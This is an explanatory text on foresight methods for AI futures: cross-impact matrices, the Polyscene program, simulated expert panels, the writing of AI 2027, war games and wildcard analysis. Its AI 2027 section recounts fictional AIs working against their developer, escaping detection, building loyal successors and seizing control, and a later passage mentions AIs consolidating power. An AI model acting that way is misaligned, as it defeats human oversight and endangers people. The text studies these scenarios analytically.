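| Stalls | Automated | Light | +3 | −1 | Fails on both |
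| Stalls | Automated | Strict | −1 | −3 | Fails on research |
| Stalls | Not automated | Light | +1 | −1 | Fails on computing |
| Stalls | Not automated | Strict | −3 | −3 | Survives |

In the second row, for example, automation pushes computing growth up by 1 and strict limits push it down by 2. The total favours a stall, which contradicts the assumption that growth continues.

Two of the eight combinations survive, but the second adds no information. Weimer-Jehle proves that when every influence counts equally in both directions, reversing every driver in a surviving combination produces another that survives. Once the combination of growth, automation and light limits had survived, the combination of their opposites had to survive too.

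The scores also imply that government limits determine every other driver, although nobody entered that directly. Only the first row survives with light limits, and only the last survives with strict limits. An analyst who doubts this should recheck the scores. The most likely mistake is the +2 from light limits to computing growth. A cap can stop a company from buying chips, but growth without a cap still requires chip factories and willing investors. If light limits have no effect on the other drivers and the remaining scores stay the same, three scenarios survive. The new one combines light limits, stalled computing and no automation. It could happen if investors lost patience, and it matters to a country deciding whether to hire inspectors.

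Another small change to the original scores raises the number of surviving combinations from two to four. If automated research attracts more investment than first assumed, so that its push on computing growth is 2 instead of 1, again in both directions, then growth and automation under strict limits survive on a tie, as does the mirror image. Few experts could say with confidence whether that score should be 1 or 2. Before writing any stories, a team should therefore change each doubtful score by one and see how the set of surviving combinations changes.

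Cross-impact balance analysis suits topics that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to work through mentally, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method began. AI fits that description fairly well. A careful person could probably reason about three drivers without the matrix, but nine would be difficult.

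Weimer-Jehle shows that adding scores in a matrix is enough to represent any rule like "automation needs both chips and good research ideas", though the analyst may have to include auxiliary drivers.

A more serious objection, made in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), is that versions without probabilities are a problem in risk assessment, where an estimate may be too high but should not be too low. An analyst who drops a combination for failing the test effectively assigns it zero probability. In the original matrix, growth and automation under strict limits failed by a single point, which is a weak reason to ignore a world in which a company has automated its research and is trying to get around a cap. Other versions of the method attach probabilities and keep such cases.

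### Searching for chains of events

All the procedures so far produce an end state, and someone still has to explain how the world got there. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues described in October 2026, instead searches for chains of events and records where they end.

The analyst first describes the starting situation and lists the possible events, what each one requires and what it changes. In the Shell example, the United States can resupply its ally only after war breaks out, and the cartel can impose an embargo only after the resupply. The analyst also lists what each actor wants, what the organisation worries about, which drivers distinguish one scenario from another, and what people currently expect. The analyst then sets a budget, which in the published cases is the maximum number of events in a chain.

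The program then looks for chains that meet the usual tests for a scenario, rewritten as strict rules:

- No forbidden combination may occur at any point. An embargo cannot stay in force after the cartel has split.
- An actor's action must serve its interests, answer something another actor did, or prepare for an action that does one of these. Events must also connect with each other, and no actor may act from a situation that has already occurred in the chain.
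- Something the organisation worries about must end differently from how it began.
- The drivers must not all end up where people expected.

The program keeps one passing chain for each combination of driver outcomes. The Shell example allows 14 chains of at most three events, including the empty chain. Two of them pass. One is war, then resupply, then embargo, and the other is a split in the cartel, then growth.

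An older program, IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, scores each event using experts' estimates of likelihood, finds the chains of events that score as most likely, and then groups similar ones. Polyscene doesn't rank chains, so familiar futures get no advantage, but a far-fetched chain appears beside a likely one with no indication of which is more likely.

Its main advantage is speed. A run on six countries took 8.4 seconds on a laptop, so an analyst can repeat it whenever the news changes. Writing the list of events takes longer. For conflicts, the team took 65 kinds of event from an existing catalogue of the ways states interact. It had no such catalogue for shipping, so it assembled 17 kinds from the research literature. Someone studying automated AI research would probably also have to build a list from the literature. The scenarios can't include an event the analyst leaves off the list,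 such as a company hiding how much of its research is already done by AI.

### Polyscene's backtests

Abdelwahed and colleagues set the starting date to 1 January 2021 and compared the results with events up to 1 January 2026. They first looked at China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. With chains of up to five events, the program produced eight outcomes, and five of the pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs actually fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not, nor did Russia and the United States. The other ten pairs stayed at peace in every outcome, and none of them went to war in reality.

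The shipping test covered the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. For each route, the program's questions were whether it would be closed, whether shipping lines would divert, and whether a manufacturer that depended on it would stop a production line.

| Route | What happened | What the program found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suez Canal | A ship blocked the canal in March 2021; lines diverted from the Red Sea from December 2023; European factories stopped work in January 2024 | The blockage (which the team does not count, because it had used that event to set its thresholds) and the diversion, but not the factory stops |
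| Panama Canal | Drought cut traffic, and Maersk moved one service's cargo by rail | A diversion, but after a blockage and around South America |
| Baltimore | A ship brought down a bridge, closing the port and diverting traffic | A blockage followed by a diversion |
| Strait of Hormuz | None of the three outcomes the program found | Three outcomes |

The model's most serious failure is that it produces no factory stops, although delayed parts halted production at Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin. The team explains that a stop takes six events (a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock) but the budget allows only five, and that a larger budget could produce one. Its own results make that doubtful, because the number of Suez outcomes stays at three with budgets of six and seven. A larger budget can only add outcomes, so seven events do not produce a stop either.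 The budget may matter less than the way the model treats late deliveries, counting each as one event however long the delay lasts.

The Panama example shows a different weakness. The program could not send cargo by rail because nobody had put a railway in the model, and it produced the diversion from a blocked canal when the actual cause was the water level. A company that prepared for a blocked canal might have been ready for the diversion, but it would not have been watching the water level.

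### What a hit is worth

The two-by-two grid covers every combination of its two drivers, so the real outcome always falls in one of the four corners, provided the axes are clear enough to tell which. Finding the outcome in the grid is therefore no evidence of the team's skill. The cross-impact matrix is easier to prove wrong, because it rejects six of the eight combinations and one of those six could occur.

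Polyscene's conflict test lies somewhere in between. The program began with a description of the situation in which three of the 15 pairs were already hostile and four more were tense, and all three wars came from those seven pairs. Naming all seven would have predicted the same wars with four false alarms, while the program had two. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than a comparison with chance suggests, since five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time.

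The match is also looser than it sounds, because the team counts a scenario as having happened if a war in it took place, whatever else was going on. Each scenario is supposed to name all the pairs at war at the end. The scenario with only Russia and Ukraine at war fits the period from February 2022 until Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in April 2024. After that, the war in Ukraine was going on whenever Iran and Israel were fighting, but no five-event scenario contains both wars. All three wars overlapped for about two days in June 2025, and even the seven-event set never has more than two at once.

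Hindsight is another problem, because the team chose the countries and shipping routes in 2026, when it could already know which had been in trouble. It reduced this problem by calibrating the conflict thresholds on weeks in 2020 and taking its shipping events from sources published before 2021, but it presents the results as an illustration, not a standalone test. A stronger test would be to publish a set of scenarios now, along with the prediction of a simple rule such as "hostile pairs fight", and compare both with what has happened five years later.

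### Scenarios from language models

Language models can write a scenario in seconds, and foresight teams have started to use them. In *The time machine* (2025), Ferrer i Picó and colleagues built generative tools into a participatory foresight exercise. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that stories from language models, though they read smoothly, often contradict themselves and include invented facts. The Government Office for Science used AI tools for some of the images and documents in its 2023 scenario set, and reported that one image mistakenly showed a group of experts signing a table.

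A more ambitious approach is to have the model supply the judgements and leave the consistency check to other software. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, did this for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulate five experts on subjects such as policy, technology and public behaviour. They prompted the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. The panel chose 15 drivers, each with three possible states, and scored every influence between them.

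That makes 1,890 scores, covering more than 14 million combinations. A human panel would need over 31 hours at one minute per score, which makes simulated experts appealing. Software then simulated 10,000 paths through the period, with random disturbances. Ten simulated stakeholders compared four of the paths and chose one, and three more simulated experts turned the chosen path into numbers for energy models. Anyone can look up the argument behind a particular score in the transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words. This is rarely possible after a human workshop.

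Ross and Ross warn that a combination can pass the consistency test and still make a poor story. In the path they chose, climate policy tightens in 2045 and public acceptance falls between 2045 and 2050. The simulation drew these two changes independently at random, but a reader would naturally conclude that the stricter policy caused a backlash. A fluent writer, human or machine, could easily supply that cause, and nobody would notice that it wasn't in the model.

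The larger difficulty is that five experts simulated by one model are not independent. They have all learned from the same data, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to five. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which would help if those models did not share much of their training data. Their demonstration shows that the whole procedure can run without people, but not that the scores are good.

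With little effort, the inspectorate could ask several models for the four scores many times and see how often the surviving combinations change. If the score for how strongly automation promotes computing growth were 1 in half the runs and 2 in the rest, the team would know that its set of scenarios depended on that score. It would still need someone who understands chip investment to judge which value is more reasonable.

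## Writing a scenario as a chain of events

Authors can also write a chain of events without a matrix of drivers or a search program. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this for superhuman AI. The story begins with clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) in December 2027. It has two endings, which run to about 2030.

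### How the team wrote AI 2027

AI 2027's authors wrote one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, then wrote what they thought would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. Eli Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, so real events kept making the drafts out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that in an early draft, California passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. The bill failed, and the published story has essentially no meaningful regulation.

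For 2025 and 2026, the authors relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the AI systems in the story do much of the research themselves, so the authors projected faster progress than those trends implied. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they wrote it, so that year's events could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

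AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than a steady trend would imply. METR had found that the time horizon for coding tasks was doubling every four months from 2024. The best public model of early 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it could complete tasks that take people that long with 50% success. Six more doublings over two years would have raised this to about 64 hours, or eight working days. In the scenario, the time horizon reaches years of work at 80% success, because AI 2027 assumes that the trend will keep speeding up.

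The team also published detailed numerical forecasts beside the story. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the computing figures early and copied them into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Those forecasts affected the spacing of the later milestones, but mostly they set out reasoning for dates the team had already chosen. An error in them would therefore weaken the case for 2027, but it would not be an error in how the team arrived at that year.

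The drafts also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

The main company in the story is OpenBrain, an invented American firm whose models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

| Date in the story | What happens | How it helps to cause the next event |
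| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI | Faster research produces a better model sooner |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | The model is now well worth stealing |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | American officials become afraid of losing their lead |
| March 2027 | Thousands of Agent-2 copies help to create Agent-3, a superhuman coder | Agent-3 builds training exercises that teach AI to choose good research problems |
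| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and makes algorithms improve 50 times faster | Agent-4 starts to design its own successor, and people can barely follow its work |
| October 2027 | Someone leaks a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company | A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep using it |

"AI 2027" allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, partly because extra coding brings diminishing returns. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so overall progress becomes roughly twice as fast.

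The story splits at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, AI systems gradually take over running the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, the new systems turn out to be aligned, and people stay in control.

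Kokotajlo and colleagues used different methods to write the two endings. For the race ending, they kept asking what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely lead from the same vote to humans remaining in control. Because they fixed that result in advance, the slowdown ending is a route to a hoped-for outcome rather than a forecast. The team tried for a while to find a version that would still end well if two or three months of extra safety work were not enough. According to Lifland, they could not make the international politics believable, and the published ending depends partly on luck.

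### What "most likely year" meant

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.

The most likely year and the median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total only passes 50% in 2030. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still believe there is an 85% chance that superhuman AI won't arrive that year.

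Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began but had moved later by publication. Lifland's, for AI that is broadly better than humans, was around 2031. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the possibilities would be slower. That label is more useful than "most likely year", and the team would have avoided some trouble by putting it at the top of the story.

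Choosing the most likely event at every step can also leave a scenario with too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. An author who always picks the most likely event will write two years in which nothing strange happens, even though the chance of at least one strange event in those 24 months is about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, though each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

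### The method's forerunner

Kokotajlo first tried the method in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which grew out of an online workshop held by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Participants wrote short histories of the future, criticised the implausible parts of each other's histories, and then revised their own. *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), by AI Impacts, says one purpose was to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. Someone who believes that AI will be dangerous, or safe, should be able to describe at least one believable way that could happen.

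Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forwards because most authors know their ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events have no ending to aim for. He admitted that some steps looked implausible and that he kept them only because he could think of nothing better. An early mistake affects everything after it, since each year builds on the last. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that each year was his best guess at a plausible continuation and that he was not confident every detail would come true. Collier found the results "frighteningly accurate".

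The main benefit for the author may be discovering steps they had not planned. While writing about chatbots year by year, Kokotajlo realised that people would ask them about their feelings, that companies might respond by training them to give dull official answers, and that customers would then demand more personality. A later, unpublished scenario led to the idea that AI companies would call for regulation once they had fallen behind. That idea reappears in AI 2027, where, in July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals push for rules to slow it down.

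### Finding missing steps through role-play

A lone author has to decide what every government and company does, and may never think of a move that one of them would find obvious. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed ways of studying what AI might become and concluded that predictions by experts in a single field tend to fare poorly, for reasons including bias, partial knowledge and hidden feedback. Avin considered workshops and role-play perhaps the most promising tools, and later helped develop a game called Intelligence Rising.

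The players represent the American and Chinese governments and large AI developers. In each round they decide which research to fund, which policies to adopt and whom to bargain with. Facilitators work out the consequences, rolling dice for those that depend on luck, and the next round starts from the new situation.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. In those games, races to build better AI made the simulated world less stable, cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises could change the course of play. Players often reached international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. Someone writing a scenario can skip that difficulty by having two countries sign a treaty and moving on to the next year.

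Role-play can suggest possible steps in a scenario, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are in reality. The designers built a game about competition, so some of the racing comes from the rules, and players don't suffer the real consequences of losing a war.

When the AI 2027 team reached the stranger parts of 2027, they stopped writing and held war games, though they did not copy any single game into the story. In one game, the players asked their advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector, which nobody on the team had been thinking about before. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this "changed everything". The American and Chinese leaders could now question each other's officials about cheating, which made a treaty easier to trust. The president also used the device to test the loyalty of people at home, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

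The AI Futures Project has since run its exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. But the game starts with a superhuman coder already built, which is the step sceptics doubt most, so the results cannot help anyone judge whether one will be built.

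### The probability of a chain

To find the probability of a whole chain, an author multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For steps *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, with the vertical bar meaning "given", this is

P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × … × P(*A*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ₋₁).

If a story has eight independent steps, each 85% likely, the chance of the whole story is 0.85⁸, or 27%. If instead the first step is 85% likely and each later one is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance is 0.85 × 0.95⁷, or 59%. If we know only that each step is 85% likely on its own, the chance of the whole story could be anywhere from 0% to 85%. It could be zero because the eight 15% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so at least one step might fail in every possible future.

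Steps can also depend on each other through a shared cause, even if none of them causes another. For example, AI might be either easy to improve, which makes every step 95% likely, or hard to improve, which makes every step 75% likely. If the two cases are equally probable, each step is still 85% likely overall, but the whole story now has a 38% chance, most of which comes from the easy case.

Lifland argues that the steps in AI 2027 are correlated. If AI automates coding within a year, that step took relatively little computing power and few new ideas, so the remaining steps to superintelligence will probably need less of both as well. An early superhuman coder is therefore evidence that takeoff will be fast, and multiplying the separate probabilities of the two would give the scenario a lower probability than its authors believe it has.

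Some steps make later ones less likely. The Chinese leaders in the story expect that they may be able to steal OpenBrain's model only once, because the company will improve its security afterwards. A second theft in the plot would therefore need a lower probability than the first. To multiply the probabilities of the steps, a reader needs the author to say whether each one assumes that the earlier steps happened.

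### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a step to a story can make people think it is more likely, even though an extra step can never raise its probability. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. Every future that fits the second description also fits the first, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

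They found a smaller effect among 245 students. Those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it an average probability of 2.2%. Those asked about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood gave 3.1%. The earthquake supplies a cause, and people find an outcome easier to believe when they can see how it could happen.

Different people answered each question in these two experiments, so nobody contradicted themselves. In another test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and compared two statements about her. Some 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. Critics have argued that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the answer more reasonable. That reading does not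 explain the analysts' result, because each analyst saw only one option.

A set of several stories can also mislead because when people split a possibility into parts and judge each one, their estimates tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Some students put natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

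Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found the same problem with scenarios. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists considered possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan, and worked through different ways each could come about. As each future became easier to imagine, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Specialists who were open to many points of view were more prone to this than those who held to one big idea, because they could imagine more of the scenarios.

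These results are a problem for AI 2027. Alexander's rewriting got people to read the story, but it also added the kind of vivid, connected detail that makes a chain of events seem likelier than it is. Kokotajlo's response to the illusion of certainty is to publish more branches. That should reduce readers' faith in any single story, but Tetlock's experts show that people can also believe too many stories at once.

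### The charge of fiction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeats the charge and puts the chance of events going exactly as described at "some very small probability". The whole scenario could be very improbable even if each step is plausible.

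Marcus is right that the exact story is very unlikely to come true, and Kokotajlo agrees that its chance is "extremely small". But an equally detailed story in which AI progress stalls would also be very unlikely to come true in every detail, so we can infer little about the probability of superintelligence from the low probability of the details. To cast doubt on superintelligence itself, a critic has to show that the outcome depends on a weak step. Marcus does this only briefly, by calling the logic of the prediction "thin".

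The AI Futures Project defends the concrete steps in *AI 2027* mainly on the grounds that they let critics say where they disagree, and let everyone check later who was right. It offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also made bets, including one with Jan Kulveit, reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, on whether the scenario will prove as accurate as *What 2026 looks like* by April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if it does and receives $100 if it doesn't.

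Wait-and-see bets of this kind are a fair test, but the defence has only partly worked. Most of the bets people offered came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The scenario contest drew about 15 entries, most of them poor in Kokotajlo's opinion. The detail helped to locate the disagreement, but nearly all of it was about the intelligence explosion, and sceptics found nothing new to argue about in many of the story's later events.

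### Making a chain easier to judge

The simplest improvement is to write a probability next to each important step, along with its assumptions, so readers can see which steps the authors believe and which they chose because the story had to be specific. Kokotajlo and colleagues did some of this, but in footnotes and interviews rather than beside the events. Lifland, for instance, recalls giving only 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story.

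In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman found that the share of respondents who judged a combination more likely than one of its parts fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A team could similarly ask its reviewers, "Out of 100 futures in which AI has automated coding by 2028, in how many does it automate the rest of AI research by 2030?"

Branch points belong where a different result would change what happens next. The committee's vote in AI 2027 is a good branch point, but an earlier step probably matters more. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4 working against the company, in which case there would be no memo or vote and the company would carry on. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catching Agent-4 and a 60% chance that the committee then votes to continue. The published route to the "race" ending, which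 requires both, has a 30% chance. But the company also carries on if Agent-4 isn't caught, so the total chance that it carries on is 80%. Someone who finds the vote far-fetched has a reason to doubt the 30% figure, but much less reason to doubt the 80% figure.

The inspectorate's team can use the same approach to forecast whether AI research will be automated by the end of 2030. Its early branch point is whether AI agents run most of the experiments at a leading company by the end of 2028. All the numbers are invented. The last figure in each calculation is the chance of automation given that the earlier events have happened.

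| Route to automated research by the end of 2030 | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents run most experiments by the end of 2028 and learn from the results which problems are worth studying | 60% × 50% × 70% | 21% |
| Agents run most experiments by then but do not learn this from the results, and a company has to teach them some other way | 60% × 50% × 30% | 9% |
| Agents run few experiments by then, but a new design later brings both skills at once | 40% × 10% | 4% |
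| Any route | | 34% |

The team can add the probabilities of the routes because no two routes can happen together. If it had described only the first route, officials might have taken 21% as the chance of automation, when the team's own beliefs imply 34%.

The team should also estimate the chance of no automation separately, route by route, to check for the effect that Tetlock found. If those routes add up to 85% and the routes to automation add up to 34%, the total is 119%, so the team has overestimated at least one route. Scaling every estimate down would put automation at 29%, but it is better to find the route that was overestimated and lower it.

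The branch point also works as a signpost. The chance of automation rises to 50% if agents run most experiments by the end of 2028, and falls to 10% if they don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing triggers like this in advance and suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. But staffing the inspectorate takes two years, so a government that waited for the result wouldn't have its inspectors until the end of 2030, possibly after AI had automated the research they were meant to inspect. It could instead hire a small core of inspectors in 2027 and decide on the rest when the result is known.

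## Adding wildcard events

The inspectorate's team put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2030 at 34%, based on routes made up of fairly ordinary steps. None of those routes includes a blockade of Taiwan, an accident that turns governments against AI, or an official order that takes a leading model off the market. Each is unlikely in any single year, but there are four years in which it could happen, and many other events could be just as disruptive. Foresight teams can add such wildcards to a scenario or a trend forecast in several ways.

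### What counts as a wildcard

Three research institutes, in Denmark, France and the United States, introduced the term "wildcard" in a joint 1992 study to mean a development or event with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact on business. John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures group, later extended the idea to whole societies and added the condition that the event is so large or arrives so fast that society cannot respond effectively. The futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller describes this change in *Thinking about the Future* (2008), a collection from RAHS, a Singaporean government programme on risk and horizon scanning.

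Under Petersen's definition, preparation can stop an event from being a wildcard. For example, a year without new chips might wreck the plans of a country that rents all its computing power but cause only minor problems for one with spare data centres.

The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen objected that calling wildcards "low probability" is misleading, because even the future that people expect may be rather unlikely. That is true of whole scenarios, since a long chain of likely steps can still be improbable. A wildcard with a 5% chance each year has a 19% chance of happening within four years, which can make it more likely than the expected scenario. It makes more sense to compare a wildcard with other single events.

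Wildcards also differ in how much anyone knows about them:

- **Events with a known mechanism and some record.** A cut in chip supply is an example. Governments have restricted chip exports before, and analysts can study what happened to prices and deliveries.
- **Events that people can name but that have no record.** A disaster that AI causes, with more than a million deaths, is an example. A team can describe how it might happen, but has no past cases to count.
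- **Events that nobody has named.**

A team can estimate the probability and effect of a cut in chip supply and, with much less confidence, those of an AI disaster. It cannot do this for an event that nobody has identified. It could add an "other" event with a 5% chance, but it would not know how that event should affect the rest of the model.

### Collecting and ranking them

Steinmüller advises against stopping at three or four wildcards, since each would then get too much attention. Outsiders can suggest wildcards through interviews, workshops or an online competition. Events that would undermine the main scenario should come first because they test it, but the list should also include favourable surprises. There are also ready-made catalogues, such as *Wild Cards* (Steinmüller and Steinmüller, 2004), which includes unlimited energy, a robot friend and telephones that make people sick.

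Reversing the assumptions behind a scenario is probably a quicker way to find wildcard events. The Government Office for Science suggests looking at policies that people expect to work, trends they expect to continue and events they do not expect. In one of its examples, agreed safety checks fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use. Another is a pleasant surprise, in which the whole world supports the same safety standards.

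A team can also look for wildcards among the drivers it rejected. The "upstream" drivers rejected in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), include a global recession, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, a backlash in which over 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want to shut down AI progress, and a leap from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. The leap would itself result from automating AI research. The centre left Taiwan out of its nine core drivers but included an invasion as an event in one of its arms-race endings. That seems the right place for it, since a scenario can include a war without the team needing versions with and without the war for every other driver.

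Teams usually rank the list by likelihood and impact. Rough judgements are enough at first, and Petersen's Arlington Impact Index offers criteria for impact. Multiplying probability by damage often fails to settle the order, even though it looks more exact. Suppose an AI disaster would cost £50 billion and has an annual chance somewhere between 0.05% and 2%. Its expected cost is between £25 million and £1 billion a year. If losing access to foreign models would cost £2 billion and has a 5–10% annual chance, its expected cost is £100–200 million a year, which falls inside the first range, so the calculation doesn't show which should rank higher. The inspectorate's team would do better to ask which events would change how many inspectors it needs.

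### Weak signals

A weak signal is an early, incomplete sign that a wildcard or a new trend may be coming. Unlike a signpost, it has no predetermined meaning. Steinmüller describes a wildcard as developing out of sight, then erupting, then becoming part of how people see the world. Weak signals appear in the hidden stage, when most people miss them or cannot pick them out from other signals.

Even a fairly good signal produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a wildcard has a 5% chance each year, and a certain sign appears in 80% of the years when it happens and 20% of the years when it doesn't. After seeing the sign, an analyst should raise the probability to only about 17%:

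(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17.

About five out of six such signs would lead to nothing.

The RAHS collection contains a good reading of a signal and a bad one. Steinmüller called the trouble with American subprime loans a strong hint of a possible earthquake in the whole financial system, and the global crisis broke the same year. In the next chapter, Petersen warned planners not to overlook the possibility that Mercedes-Benz "may well within two years" launch a diesel car that ran largely on water, which the company did not do. Thinking broadly about the future means spending time on many ideas like the water-fueled car.

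### Trend-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon, an American futurist, developed trend-impact analysis in the 1970s to allow for unexpected events, according to Roland Berger's *A brief history of predicting the unpredictable*. An analyst first extends a trend as if nothing unusual will happen, then lists events that could change the trend, estimates the probability and effect of each, and recalculates the forecast.

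The inspectorate's team can do this for computing power. At the current pace, the computing capacity of AI chips sold each year grows 2.5-fold annually, or 39-fold in four years. Suppose each year starts with a 5% chance of a disruption, such as a blockade of Taiwan, that cuts growth to 1.2-fold a year from then on.

| Disruption begins | Calculation | Growth over four years | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
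| Year 1 | 1.2⁴ | 2.1-fold | 5.00% |
| Year 2 | 2.5 × 1.2³ | 4.3-fold | 4.75% |
| Year 3 | 2.5² × 1.2² | 9-fold | 4.51% |
| Year 4 | 2.5³ × 1.2 | 19-fold | 4.29% |
| Never | 2.5⁴ | 39-fold | 81.45% |

The mean, which weights each result by its probability, falls from 39-fold to about 33-fold. The median stays at 39-fold because more than half of the possible futures have no disruption. It would change only if the annual chance of disruption were above about 16%. Someone who publishes only a median can therefore add a serious wildcard without changing the published number.

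The mean, 33-fold, is not much more helpful, since no row of the table ends there. A planner needs to see the bad cases, including the one run in twenty that ends near 2.1-fold. Growth stays below the team's sixfold threshold only if a disruption occurs in the first two years, so the chance of a stall from this wildcard is about 10%.

That figure depends heavily on how long the disruption lasts. If growth returned to 2.5-fold after one bad year, four-year growth would be 19-fold no matter when a single disruption came, and the chance of a stall from one disruption would fall from 10% to zero. If the disruption were permanent but its annual probability were twice as high, the chance of a stall would rise to 19%. Experts may have spent far more time debating the probability of a blockade than how quickly chip factories would recover.

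CFG used something close to this method to project the size of the largest training run. In each scenario, growth started at between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold a year and then slowed. CFG then adjusted the curves for particular events. Growth falls after the invasion of Taiwan in one ending and after a major AI incident in 2028 in two others. In "Loss of Control" it rises above the trend in 2031 and 2032, as AI systems try to consolidate their power. CFG gave these events no probabilities, so its curves show how each event would affect computing power but not how much weight a planner should give it.

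### Several wildcards at once

A wildcard with a 5% annual chance will probably not happen within four years. But if there are five such wildcards and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens in that time is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. A war over Taiwan could bring new export controls and a market crash. The chance of seeing at least one of the five events would be 19% if they always happened together and 93% if no two ever happened in the same four years.

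Steinmüller goes further, arguing that over a long enough period the probability that at least one wildcard occurs approaches one, so the probability of the mainstream scenario approaches zero. The first claim is reasonable, but the second holds only if each wildcard would prevent the mainstream scenario, and some would not. For example, a chip shortage might slow AI research by a year while an unexpected new design speeds it up by about as much.

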